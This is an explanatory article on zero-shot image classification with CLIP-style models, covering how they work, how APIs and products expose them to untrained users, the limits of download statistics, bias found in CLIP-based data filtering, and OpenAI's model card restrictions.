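# CLIP-style image models used without testing: zero-shot classification through APIs, and who checks bias and safety before deployment

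## How a CLIP-style model turns typed labels into an image classifier

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network takes in images, the other takes in text, and together they score how well any text matches any image. To classify a picture, a user types labels such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the label with the higher score is the answer. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user supplies no example images of dogs or cats.

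A year later, a group at the Oxford Artificial Intelligence Society described who might be doing this. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) wrote that models such as CLIP were "readily available through APIs", so that "non-technical users" could exploit their high performance "out of the box". An API, or application programming interface, is a service that other software can call. Here, the user's software sends an image and some labels and gets scores back. "Out of the box" means with the default settings and without further training or testing on the user's own task. Berg and colleagues were worried because the models learn damaging associations from web data that is too large for anyone to check by hand, and each new use is another place where those associations can appear.

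The claim is one sentence in an introduction, and it has better support on the availability of the models than on their users. To show that the models were available, Berg and colleagues cited two services that they had visited in March 2022, a "semantic image API" from Evertrove and the Inference API of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. That is good evidence that the services existed. For the users, they cited *Bias Out-of-the-Box* by Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), a study of the text generator GPT-2 that involved no images. Kirk and colleagues left GPT-2 on its default settings because they assumed that a non-expert would do the same. They generated 396,000 completions of sentences such as "The woman works as a ..." and found that eight jobs made up half of the answers for women, compared with sixteen for men. This is evidence about how a default model behaves,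 but not about who runs one, since neither group observed any users.

"Non-technical" is also a loose term, because it can include people who program. Calling an API usually takes a few lines of code, so the user may be a web developer who programs every day but has never trained a model. The user may also be a shop manager who clicks a button in somebody else's product. Both lack machine-learning training, which is the skill that matters for testing.

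### Training on image-text pairs

Each of CLIP's two networks is an encoder, which turns its input into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings in OpenAI's original models have between 512 and 1,024 numbers, and a model's image and text embeddings are the same length. Software can therefore treat both as arrows in the same space and compare their directions, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

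The angles have no meaning until the model is trained. To train it, OpenAI collected 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that had accompanied it. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP* (2021), describes the training task as picking out, from 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets, the one that came with a given image. Nobody had to label the images, because they were already paired with text on the web.

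The training procedure adjusts both encoders so as to lower a quantity called the contrastive loss. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write it out for a batch of image-text pairs. With $N$ for the number of pairs, and in slightly simpler notation, it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\left(\log a_i+\log b_i\right),\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(t\,s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(t\,s_{ij})},\qquad b_i=\frac{\exp(t\,s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(t\,s_{ji})}$$

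Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, which is the dot product of their embeddings after both are scaled to length one. Image $i$ and text $i$ are a true pair. The number $t$ magnifies differences between similarities, and training adjusts it along with the encoders. The fraction $a_i$ is the true text's share of the total when image $i$ is compared with every text in the batch. The fraction $b_i$ is the true image's share when text $i$ is compared with every image. If every true pair had a share of 1 in both directions, the logarithms and the loss would be zero. If the encoders did no better than chance on a batch of 32,768, each share would be 1/32,768 and the loss would be about 10.4.

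The loss falls when a matching pair is more similar than the other pairs in its batch, but it does not require a good match to reach any particular level of similarity. Training also treats every other text in the batch as unrelated to the image, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues call "noisy and imperfect". If two beach photographs have near-identical captions, for example, each caption counts as a mismatch for the other photograph. Learning any regularity that links words to pictures on the web can lower the loss, whether or not people would endorse it. If most web photographs captioned "nurse" show women, an image embedding that records gender helps to pick the right caption, so the model learns that association along with the useful ones.

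OpenAI's best CLIP model took two weeks to train on 256 graphics processors. Few organisations will repeat that for a small task of their own, and they don't need to, because they can reuse a CLIP-style model that has already been trained.

### From a typed label to a percentage

Turning the trained encoders into a classifier takes very little:

1. The user types the class names, say "dog" and "cat".
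2. The software puts each name into a short sentence, or prompt, typically "a photo of a dog".
3. The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding, and the image encoder does the same for the picture.
4. The software computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each prompt.
5. It multiplies each similarity by a constant, which is 100 in OpenAI's released code.
6. It applies the softmax function: raise $e$ to the power of each score, then divide each result by the sum of them all. The outputs are positive and add up to 100%.
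7. The label with the largest percentage is the answer.

In symbols, with $\mathbf{v}$ for the image embedding, $\mathbf{w}_y$ for the embedding of label $y$, and $\tau$ for a constant equal to 1/100 here, the percentage for label $y$ is

$$p_y=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}_y/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over the labels on the user's list. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives this formula as background, so the recipe was still standard more than five years after CLIP's release. It is the fraction $a_i$ of the training loss, with the user's labels in the place of the other captions in the batch.

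To illustrate the formula with an invented example, suppose a user classifies a photograph of a fox with the labels "dog", "cat" and "rabbit", without thinking to include "fox". The cosine similarities are 0.27 for "dog", 0.25 for "cat" and 0.22 for "rabbit". Multiplying by 100 gives 27, 25 and 22, which the softmax turns into the percentages in the third column. The last column shows the result after the user adds "fox", with a similarity of 0.28.

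| Label | Similarity | Three labels offered | Four labels offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.27 | 88% | 26% |
| cat | 0.25 | 12% | 4% |
| rabbit | 0.22 | 1% | under 1% |
| fox | 0.28 | not offered | 70% |

The percentages compare only the labels on the user's list, so a high percentage doesn't mean the label fits the picture well. With the first list, the model gives "dog" 88% for the picture of a fox. Adding one more label, which takes 70%, cuts "dog" to 26%, although the picture and its similarity to "dog" stay the same. Subtracting 0.10 from every similarity in the table would make every label fit much worse but leave each percentage unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the gaps between similarities. Even for a photograph of an empty car park, the dog, cat and rabbit percentages would add up to 100. The gaps are narrow, but the multiplier is large, so a lead of 0.01 in similarity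 multiplies the odds between two labels by about 2.7, and a lead of 0.05 multiplies them by about 148.

Real output follows the same pattern. A demonstration in the code repository for OpenAI's *CLIP* gives the model one image and the labels "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", which score 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. Those scores correspond to a lead of only about 0.055 in cosine similarity for "a diagram". A second demonstration uses a picture from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 categories, with all 100 category names as labels. "Snake" scores 65.3%, "turtle" 12.3%, "sweet pepper" 3.8%, "lizard" 1.9% and "crocodile" 1.8%. If the only labels had been "turtle" and "lizard", "turtle" would have scored about 87% for the same picture.

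Choosing the labels and their wording is called class design, and it is nearly all the design work in zero-shot use. The user decides how many classes to have, how finely to divide them and what to leave out. Adding "none of these" does not fully solve the problem of the missing fox, because the software compares those words with the picture as it would any other label. OpenAI wrote in 2021 that class design "can heavily influence both model performance and model biases". In its own bias tests, adding a single label changed how often the model put demeaning labels on photographs of young people. According to OpenAI, the classifiers can also be sensitive to phrasing and sometimes need trial and error to perform well, so users need some way to tell when the output is wrong.

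Later models changed the training data, and some changed the loss. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) covers OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart whose models were trained on up to two billion public image-text pairs. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, presented a Google DeepMind family trained on 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Meta CLIP 2*, used image-text pairs from the worldwide web, while most earlier efforts had used only the English part. Tschannen and colleagues report higher zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 everyday categories, with 85.0% for their best model and 75.5% for a large CLIP model from OpenAI. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which ranks image encoders by how well they work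 when joined to a language model, still includes OpenAI's CLIP. SigLIP 2 encoders hold the first six places, and OpenAI's CLIP ranks 25th with one language model and 36th with another.

Zhai and colleagues designed SigLIP's training to treat each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question, so in principle the model could give every label on a list a low score when the right one is missing. But according to *BiCLIP* (2026), people who classify images with SigLIP typically put its scores through the same softmax over the candidate labels. SigLIP adds a learned constant to every score, which helps set the level at which a pair counts as a match. That constant cancels out in the softmax, so the user is again only comparing labels with one another.

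### Labelled images and the occasion for testing

Before CLIP, building an image classifier for a new task required labelled images. As OpenAI described the process, a machine-learning practitioner builds a new dataset, adds an output head (a final layer with one output for each class) and fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on the new data. ImageNet, one of the largest labelling efforts, took more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images in 22,000 categories. A small business with a small task would still need some labelled images, though far fewer.

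Practitioners hold back some of their labelled images as a test set, run the finished classifier on them, and count the mistakes, because accuracy on the training images would overstate how well the classifier handles new ones. With this older method, anyone who had the data to build a classifier also had the data to check it, and textbook practice was to do both.

OpenAI's repository contains examples of both routes. The example that trains a classifier on CLIP's embeddings loads separate training and test portions of CIFAR-100, fits the classifier to the first, and prints its accuracy on the second. It includes a note that one of the settings should be chosen using a further held-out portion. The zero-shot example loads a single picture and prints only the top five labels. Its code also loads the picture's correct category but never uses it. The lack of a test is no sign of negligence in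 a demonstration of just over thirty lines, but someone who copies the example gets a working classifier without learning how often it is wrong.

Building a classifier this way no longer requires labelled images, so testing becomes a separate job that somebody has to decide to do. A user can still label a hundred pictures by hand in an afternoon and compare those labels with the model's output. Without such a test, a high error rate can go unnoticed even on an easy task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, OpenAI measured zero-shot CLIP at 88% accuracy, while humans reach 99.75%. An office might type in the names of the ten digits and use the resulting classifier to read five-digit postcodes from scanned forms. If its forms resemble MNIST and the errors are independent, nearly half of the postcodes will contain at least one wrong digit. A test on a hundred hand-labelled digits would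 have revealed about twelve mistakes.

However, when OpenAI announced CLIP, it argued that zero-shot scores are a better guide to how a model performs beyond the benchmark. A conventional classifier trains on the same kind of data as the benchmark used to test it, so its score can overstate how well it does elsewhere. Zero-shot CLIP does not train for the benchmark in this way. OpenAI checked the effect of doing so by fitting a classifier to CLIP's embeddings with ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average performance on seven other datasets did not improve. If published zero-shot scores are less prone to overstatement, users have better grounds for relying on them without running their own tests.

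Published benchmark scores are more useful for tasks that resemble the benchmarks than for tasks people make up themselves, because each score applies to a particular list of labels and set of pictures. A new list has no published score, and the model's accuracy varies too much between tasks to guess one. OpenAI found that zero-shot CLIP was competitive with trained classifiers on many datasets, but only slightly better than random guessing at counting the objects in an image or judging how near the closest car is. It was also weak at distinguishing car models, aircraft variants and flower species. The software returns percentages in the same format for all of these tasks.

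### Developers, hosts, deployers and the people in the pictures

The developer, the host and the deployer might each be responsible for running the missing test. The developer is the organisation that trained and released the model, such as OpenAI for CLIP or Google DeepMind for SigLIP 2. The host offers the model to others, for download or through an API, as Hugging Face does. The deployer uses the model in a product or a decision, so the non-technical user in Berg and colleagues' sentence is a deployer. One company can have more than one role. A developer that sells access to its own model is also a host, and a firm that trains a model for its own photo app is both developer and deployer. The people in the pictures may have none of these roles, and they usually have no say over the labels.

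The developer, the deployer and the API host each lack something needed for a good test. The developer can run benchmarks before release and study the training data. Only OpenAI can study its 400 million training pairs, because it never published them. But a developer cannot know which labels people will type, and the classifier does not exist until they type them. The deployer knows the labels, the images and the purpose, but may not know that a test is needed. A host that runs an API receives the labels and images, but may not know what the customer does with the results. If a user downloads the model instead, the host does not see the labels or images either.

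How much a missing test matters depends on the task. Berg and colleagues compared sorting dogs by breed with scoring human faces for criminality, a use they thought might have no ethical justification. The software runs the same steps for both tasks, and the user only has to type a different list of labels.

They distinguish two kinds of harm, as Kirk and colleagues had done for text. Representational harm demeans or stereotypes a group, regardless of any decision that follows. Allocational harm gives a group less access to jobs, services or other goods. Image search, which uses the same similarity scores to rank images against a fixed text, can cause both. If a search for "doctor" returns mostly men and a search for "nurse" mostly women, the results reinforce a stereotype. If the order of the faces influences a recruiter's view of who suits a job, someone may lose an interview.

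Some skews in search results are harmless. Berg and colleagues expect a search for "19th century dockworker" to return mostly men, and they use the word "bias" only for skewed results on queries that should be unrelated to demographic group, such as "a good person". They concede that someone has to decide which queries those are, and that the answer varies with place and purpose.

Their own measurements cover only representational harm. They ranked photographs of faces against phrases such as "a photo of a smart person", and CLIP's top results for that phrase were heavily male. They left allocational harm to future work in particular settings with the people affected. A face dataset is enough to measure a skewed ranking, but to learn whether the skew deprives anyone of a job, a researcher would have to examine the deployer's product and the decisions people make with it.

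## How the models reach users, and what they are used for

Berg and colleagues had in mind someone who uses a trained model as is. The skill this requires depends on how the model reaches the user. A programmer can download CLIP and run it with a few lines of Python, while someone searching an online shop may use it without knowing it exists.

### From a few lines of code to a search box

The most direct route is to download the model's weights, the numbers set during training. On Hugging Face, the page for CLIP ViT-L/14, a version with about 400 million weights, gives short instructions above OpenAI's *Model Card*, which describes the model. Three statements of code import the software library, load the model, and give it the address of a picture and a list of labels, which in the example are "animals", "humans" and "landscape". The library does everything else, including writing the prompts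 and calculating the percentages. Users have to be able to install Python and the library, but can then make a new classifier by changing the labels.

The software company Ultralytics offers a similar tool for searching a folder of images with CLIP. The user names the folder and types a query such as "a dog sitting on a bench". The tool comes with a basic web page, so one person can set it up for colleagues who never see the code.

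A hosted API replaces the installation with an account. Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, runs CLIP on its own servers and gives each customer a key. Roboflow's *CLIP* documentation lists three endpoints, which are web addresses that accept requests from a customer's software:

- `/clip/embed_image` takes a picture and returns its embedding.
- `/clip/embed_text` takes one text or a list of texts and returns their embeddings.
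- `/clip/compare` takes a subject, such as a picture, and a list of prompts, and returns a similarity score for each prompt.

In Roboflow's sample request to the third endpoint, the customer sends a key, the web address of a picture of a dog, and the prompts "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a car". The endpoint returns three numbers, which round to 0.273, 0.199 and 0.210.

Those three numbers are raw cosine similarities, so the customer still has to turn them into a decision. Multiplying them by the usual 100 and applying a softmax would give "dog" about 99.8%. A web developer who has never read about CLIP could easily mistake 0.273 for a 27% probability, and might also wonder why a picture of a dog scores higher for "car" than for "cat". Interpreting the answer takes some knowledge of how the model works, in addition to the ordinary programming skill needed to call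 the endpoint.

Other cloud services sell only the embeddings. Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, published a tutorial that uses Cohere's Embed-3 model alongside CLIP. Embed-3 runs as a web service, and a free trial key allows five calls a minute and 1,000 a month. The programmer has to store the embeddings in a database and write the code that finds the nearest ones. This is more work than calling Roboflow's comparison endpoint, but it suits large collections because the software embeds each picture only once, however many searches follow. Another Elastic tutorial shows how to build an image search with Jina AI's CLIP-style model, Jina CLIP v2, which accepts queries in 89 languages.

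Some search engines compute the embeddings themselves. With Typesense's *Image Search API*, whose documentation the company last updated in August 2026, a developer adds an image field to a collection's settings and names a CLIP model there. Typesense then computes an embedding for every picture the developer adds and every query a visitor types. Visitors can search by description, by a picture already in the collection or by one they upload. They need no technical skill and cannot choose which model ranks the results.

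Frigate, a program for recording and analysing security-camera video, leaves more decisions to its users. It tracks objects in the video and lets users search for them by description. Users can also set up a "trigger", described in Frigate's *Semantic Search*, which makes the program act automatically when the image or description of a tracked object closely matches a chosen picture or text. The triggers use Jina AI's CLIP models. Frigate recommends editing triggers in the graphical interface, where users can start a new one by right-clicking an object.

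The owner also chooses how close the match has to be. According to Frigate, a threshold of 0.8 produces fewer false alarms but may miss similar objects, while 0.6 catches more and goes off more often. The better value depends on the cameras, the light and the objects, so the owner has to find it by trial and error. Installing and configuring Frigate takes some technical skill, but afterwards a member of the household who cannot program can create an automatic rule that depends on a CLIP-style model. Of the products described here, this comes closest to the use that worried Berg and colleagues.

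### What download counts measure

Hugging Face shows each model's download count for the last 30 days. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the figures are large and erratic.

| Hugging Face listing | Downloads in the previous 30 days |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 52.1 million |
| 11 March 2025 | 42.1 million |
| 14 March 2025 | 54.3 million |
| April 2026 | 28.8 million |
| May 2026 | 33 million |
| August 2026 | 6.4 million |

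These download figures cannot be counts of people. Hugging Face (2026) reported a total of 13 million users in 2025, less than half the downloads of this one model in April 2026. People can download CLIP without an account, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the same users or machines download the model repeatedly.

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files as a download, usually requests for a small settings file called `config.json`. This includes HEAD requests, which retrieve information about a file without its contents. A program can therefore raise the count without downloading the model. Hugging Face also states in its documentation for publishers that its download figures "are not deduplicated by user".

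In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak reported that a private model they had uploaded but never used already had about 11 downloads. A Hugging Face staff member replied that the company's own hosted API raised the counter whenever it loaded a model. This was an early version of the system, and the staff member hoped to exclude such requests. But a later post by Hugging Face's yjernite, *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, lists other complications, including virtual machines whose internet addresses change, VPNs, and downloads that the company later removes as spam.

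Automated testing is another source of downloads. Many software projects run tests each time a programmer changes the code, often on a temporary machine that starts out empty and has to download any model the tests need. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests download OPT-125M, a small text model that few people use for anything else. Hugging Face wrote in its 2026 review that automated systems inflate the counts of small models. CLIP ViT-L/14 is small by current standards. The analyst firm theCUBE Research found that, among models that state their size, those with under a billion parameters (weights) account for 83% of all-time downloads.

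If a company has a thousand servers and each one downloads CLIP again every hour, that makes 720,000 downloads in a 30-day month for what may be a single application. The two listings from March 2025 fit this kind of automated traffic better than downloads by individual people. The 30-day total rose from 42.1 to 54.3 million in three days. If the days that dropped out of the total were average, the three new days would have needed about 16 million downloads between them, almost four times the usual rate. A few large automated users could have caused this jump, but so could a delayed update of the counter.

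The fall from 33 million in May 2026 to 6.4 million in August is even harder to interpret. It might reflect lost interest, the end of a few automated jobs, or a change in how Hugging Face counts. The company was having trouble with a related counter at the time. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user reported that all-time totals, which should never decrease, had gone down in June 2026. The total for one language model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell by 1.7 million in five days. Hugging Face staff called this a known issue that the team was working on. The thread is about all-time totals and does not mention CLIP, so it doesn't explain the fall, but it is a good reason not to read the August figure as proof that four-fifths of CLIP's users had left.

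Longpre and colleagues had access to better data. Several of them work at Hugging Face, and they used its internal records of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They removed much of the repetition in two steps:

1. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day.
2. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total.

This left about 851,000 models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. For their rankings, they also counted only downloads made within a year of a model's creation, reasoning that old software keeps fetching old models long after people have moved to better ones. With this filter, CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked fourth among all models, with 2.1% of downloads over the whole period.

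Because of the one-year rule, that 2.1% reflects only the model's first year on Hugging Face. OpenAI last updated the model's repository there in September 2023, so the repository is at least that old, and the filter would exclude all of its 2025 downloads. The ranking is good evidence that CLIP was among the most widely adopted open models in its first year on the site, but it doesn't show how many people use the model now.

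In more recent data from Longpre and colleagues, a smaller CLIP model that had been converted to another format ranked ninth among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 0.8% of downloads, so CLIP was still in demand. But the share of downloads going to image-embedding models, the category that includes CLIP, fell from 14.8% in 2023 to 6.6% in 2025. Text generators grew from 11.0% to 20.3% over the same years, so much of the decline may come from growth elsewhere rather than from people giving up image embeddings.

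Newer CLIP-style models are downloaded far less than CLIP ViT-L/14, which dates from 2021. In April 2026, Hugging Face listed 2.44 million monthly downloads for FashionCLIP, a version for clothing, and 831,000 for BiomedCLIP, a version for medicine. The most downloaded Meta CLIP 2 model had 47,900, about one six-hundredth as many as CLIP ViT-L/14. This may be because most people choose the famous older model, or because old programs keep downloading it and nobody has changed the code.

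Download counts can be too low as well as too high. A company that downloads CLIP once and stores it can serve a million customers without adding to the total. Roboflow's customers send their requests to Roboflow, so those requests don't appear in Hugging Face's counts. The counts also don't show what a model is used for. The original Stable Diffusion image generators use the text half of CLIP ViT-L/14 to interpret prompts, not to classify images, and some of the software for running them downloads it from OpenAI's repository.

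Sources disagree somewhat about how seriously to take such figures. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) assumes that people use heavily downloaded models in the real world. Longpre and colleagues describe download figures as "at best proxies for real usage" and recommend them for broad trends and relative popularity. Their reading seems better. The data leave little doubt that CLIP has been very popular, but they can't be converted into a number of users, let alone a number of untested classifiers.

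### Who the users are

Download counts don't distinguish people from test machines, or experts from beginners, which weakens the support for the claim about non-technical users. Berg and colleagues relied on Kirk and colleagues, whose only data on use were downloads. Kirk and colleagues reported that GPT-2 had 526,000 downloads in May 2021, three times as many as the next text generator. They used a model's downloads as a guide to how much harm its biases could do, and reasonably chose the most popular model to study.

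Evertrove, an image-search API and one of the two services that Berg and colleagues cited, shows little sign of a large following. Its page on Product Hunt, a site where visitors can follow and review new products, has one follower and no reviews. It may still have had paying customers who didn't use Product Hunt.

Two studies deal more directly with users, although neither is about CLIP. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) is based on interviews with engineers who take models from Hugging Face. Most of them trained the model further on data for their own task or built a new model on top of it. They tended to choose models from large technology companies, partly because they believed these companies had cleaned their training data carefully. These engineers have task data and can test what they build, so they are not the people Berg and colleagues were worried about. But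 the researchers set out to study engineers, so the interviews could not have included many other kinds of users.

The other study, *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024), looked at discussions on Hugging Face's forums. The most common problems included understanding what a model does, interpreting its output, and finding a complete solution for a particular task. Some posters were evidently trying to use models they did not understand. This is the best evidence here that such users exist, but it doesn't show how common they are, because people who have no trouble seldom ask for help and the forums cover every type of model.

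Since 2022, AI coding agents have also made CLIP usable by people who cannot program. A user can ask for an image classifier, and the agent can install the library and write the few lines of Python that CLIP requires. The classifier is tested only if the user asks for a test or the agent proposes one. Hugging Face reported in 2026 that agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor had made tens of millions of requests to its site, where they search for models, build datasets and run training jobs. It did not report who had instructed the agents or how many of the requests involved CLIP.

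By late 2026, a person with twenty photographs to sort can upload them to a general chat assistant and explain the categories in ordinary language instead of using CLIP. This has probably replaced some casual zero-shot classification, but how much is unknown. Commercial assistants run on their makers' own servers, so Hugging Face's download counts don't include them, and Longpre and colleagues studied only open models. The falling share of image-embedding downloads could reflect a move to assistants, but it could equally reflect the growth of other open models.

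CLIP-style models keep a practical advantage for large collections. Roboflow found that a mid-sized CLIP model took 3.9 milliseconds to embed one image on a single Nvidia L4 processor, so a million photographs would take about 65 minutes. Each later search only needs to embed the query and compare it with the stored embeddings. An assistant that had not indexed the photographs would have to look through all of them again for every new question. This may be why the products with current documentation are mostly for search, where an untrained user types a query rather than designing a set of classes.

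### Search, cameras and content moderation

NVIDIA's *Visual Search* describes one such tool, which searches video using SigLIP 2 embeddings. It compares the query with individual frames and returns a clip if any frame, or an object detected within a frame, matches. NVIDIA recommends it for things that appear only briefly, such as a stop sign, a construction cone or a wet road surface. Matching frame by frame makes it easier to find a sign that is visible for half a second, but one mistaken match is enough to return the wrong clip.

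In Roboflow's tutorial *How to Build a Photo Memories App with CLIP*, the reader embeds a folder of photographs, types a theme such as "san francisco", and turns the closest matches into a video slideshow. This requires no training or labelled photographs. A mistake, such as including a picture of Lisbon, would at worst confuse the family watching.

Content moderation has more serious consequences, and there is less evidence that anyone uses CLIP for it in this way. Roboflow's *How to Build a Semantic Image Search Engine* (2023) shows how to build an image search on the free tiers of two cloud services, and notes that the same design can be extended to content filtering. Vultr, which rents out servers, suggests searching video frames with CLIP to audit social media content and enforce policies on user-uploaded videos. Both tutorials describe what customers could do with the computing these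 companies sell, and neither is a report from a platform that moderates its users' posts this way.

Turning a search tool into a moderation filter takes little technical work. A program that ranks pictures by their similarity to "violence" becomes a filter when somebody adds a rule to block everything above a certain score. A person searching can ignore bad results, but the rule blocks every picture above that score, including those that people posted and the model scored wrongly. Frigate's triggers also act without waiting for a person to look.

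There appear to be no public data on outcomes for any of these products, such as how often Frigate's triggers respond to the wrong object, how often shoppers using Typesense miss what they were looking for, or how many posts a CLIP-based filter has wrongly blocked. Users would have trouble collecting some of these numbers themselves. For example, a shopper who searches for boots can see that the third result is a sandal, but not that the shop has a suitable pair that the model ranked two-hundredth.

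### Filtering training data: the DataComp study

Researchers have examined one real use in detail. Developers need very large numbers of images with matching descriptions to train image models. They can collect these from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by pairing each image with its alt text, the description a web page provides for people who cannot see the image. Much of this text is missing or poor. A survey of the million most popular websites found that 22.1% of home page images had no alt text, and that 10.9% of those with alt text had useless text such as "blank". Other sites write alt text to rank higher in search results.

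Billions of image-text pairs are too many to check by hand, so several dataset projects used OpenAI's CLIP to filter them. The software computes the cosine similarity between each image and its text and keeps only pairs that score above a threshold. The non-profit group LAION set the threshold at 0.3 for LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million pairs. DataComp, an academic project that compares ways of selecting training data, used CLIP to keep the top 30% of pairs. Developers then trained other models on the filtered data, including the OpenCLIP family and Stable Diffusion.

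In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined whose pictures this filtering removes. They took 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, DataComp's unfiltered collection, and repeated DataComp's filtering with CLIP ViT-L/14 and a threshold of 0.243, which left 3.84 million pairs. They then compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that survived the filter.

Hong and colleagues first searched the text for words that name a group of people. Pairs whose text contained "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed much less often than pairs with other identity words. Earlier research had found the same pattern in a word blocklist for cleaning text datasets, but that list was meant to remove offensive material, which CLIP was not trained to do. They left "black" and "white" out of this analysis because a manual check showed that these words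 mostly described clothes.

Next they looked for ordinary words that passed the filter at different rates in texts about women and texts about men. "Queen", "girl" and "valentines" passed more often in texts that mentioned women, while "technology", "career" and "person" passed more often in texts that mentioned men. A text can therefore be more likely to pass if it fits a stereotype, even though the filter's stated purpose is to check whether the words describe the picture.

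Hong and colleagues ran a sample of 100,000 images through Rekognition, Amazon's face-analysis service. About 11,000 contained exactly one face. Rekognition labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more after. Female-labelled faces fell from about 41% of the total to 38%, a modest change that widened an existing gap. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that a group with fewer pictures to start with also loses a larger share of them.

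Below the age of 20, faces labelled female were more common than faces labelled male and passed the filter more often, while the reverse was true above 20. The filter thus tended to remove older women and younger men.

Because Rekognition's errors differ between groups, Hong and colleagues checked the result with a second method. They compared CLIP's embeddings of the faces with its embeddings of photographs from the Chicago Face Database, in which people had reported their own gender and race. By this method, 24.9% of female-labelled images passed (608 of 2,444), compared with 27.6% of male-labelled images (847 of 3,070), a smaller gap in the same direction.

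The results for race fit the idea of exclusion amplification less well. Images that the second method labelled Black had the highest pass rate, followed by those labelled Latino, White and Asian, even though White-labelled images made up 66.8% of the faces before filtering. Among Black-labelled images, the pass rate was 35% for men and 29% for women. The filter does not always favour the largest group, so an auditor has to measure each group separately.

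The differences by language were much larger. English was the most common language in the unfiltered text, at 35.5%. The filter passed 48% of English texts, compared with 30% of all pairs, so English would make up about 57% of the filtered data. Spanish, Dutch and French had the next highest pass rates, and other languages generally did worse. This is expected because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, but LAION had used the same type of filter to build a dataset meant to support research on other languages. Websites from non-Western countries also had lower pass rates. Among English texts alone, that gap was smaller but remained for some countries.

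Stock-photo sites passed the filter at the highest rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next. A shop that sells photographs needs to describe them accurately, and the filter selects images whose text matches them. Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to each other, was among the twenty sites with the highest pass rates. Hong and colleagues point out that the filter therefore favours material likely to be under copyright.

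Hong and colleagues are cautious about what caused these differences. They identified the groups with keywords and software, not from how the people in the pictures described themselves. Some groups may also appear more often on websites with good alt text, and if so, even an unbiased filter would keep more of their images. The study shows that the filter removed different shares of these groups in this sample, but not that it would treat two pictures differently if they differed only in the group shown. The researchers also did not train models on the data with and without filtering, so they could not measure how much the missing pictures affect the people who use those models.

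The study also suggests that specialists who run tests can miss bias, as well as non-technical users who don't know that a test is needed. The specialists behind LAION and DataComp tested their filters, but mainly by how well the resulting models performed on benchmarks such as zero-shot ImageNet classification. A filter can do well on that measure while removing more pictures of older women, because ImageNet's score is an average over categories of objects and animals.

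## What model cards, licences and service terms tell the user

OpenAI advised against nearly all of the products described so far. Its model card for CLIP puts every deployed use out of scope, including shop search, security-camera triggers and moderation filters. But the code's licence has no such limit, and several companies that offer CLIP to customers have shortened OpenAI's advice or left it out.

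### OpenAI's model card

A model card is a short document, published with a model, that sets out its intended uses, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. In its card for CLIP, OpenAI presents the model as a research output intended primarily for AI researchers, who would study its robustness, generalisation and biases. OpenAI writes that it did not develop CLIP for general deployment, and that before anyone deploys models like it, "researchers will first need to carefully study their capabilities" in the setting where they will be used.

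The card then sets four limits on use:

- Any deployed use is out of scope, "whether commercial or not".
- Even for undeployed uses, such as image search in a constrained environment, OpenAI recommends against CLIP unless there has been thorough in-domain testing with a "specific, fixed class taxonomy".
- Surveillance and facial recognition are always out of scope, however well the model performs.
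- Users should keep to English, because OpenAI did not deliberately train CLIP in other languages or evaluate it on them.

In-domain testing means testing on the same kind of pictures that the user will have. A fixed class taxonomy is a list of labels that stays the same after the test. Someone sorting warehouse photographs into six categories can meet both conditions, but a shop with an ordinary search box can't, because visitors may type anything. Even if the shop tested its hundred most common queries, visitors might type others.

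In the model card, OpenAI says its safety assessment showed "a high need for task specific testing", especially because CLIP's performance varied with the choice of classes. When OpenAI sorted photographs of people into crime-related and animal categories, it found large disparities by race and gender, which shifted when it changed the list of categories. It concluded that untested and unconstrained deployment was potentially harmful in any use. OpenAI separately excludes surveillance and facial recognition because there were too few testing norms and checks to ensure fair use. A deployer could address the first concern by running a good test, but that would not make up for the lack of norms and checks.

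OpenAI's model card for CLIP is not entirely consistent about deployment. One passage rules it out altogether, while another describes what researchers have to do before they deploy the model, which a reader could take as permission. OpenAI also wrote that deployment was "currently" out of scope. That word was still in the card in August 2026, more than five years after the model's release, and OpenAI had not explained what would end the restriction.

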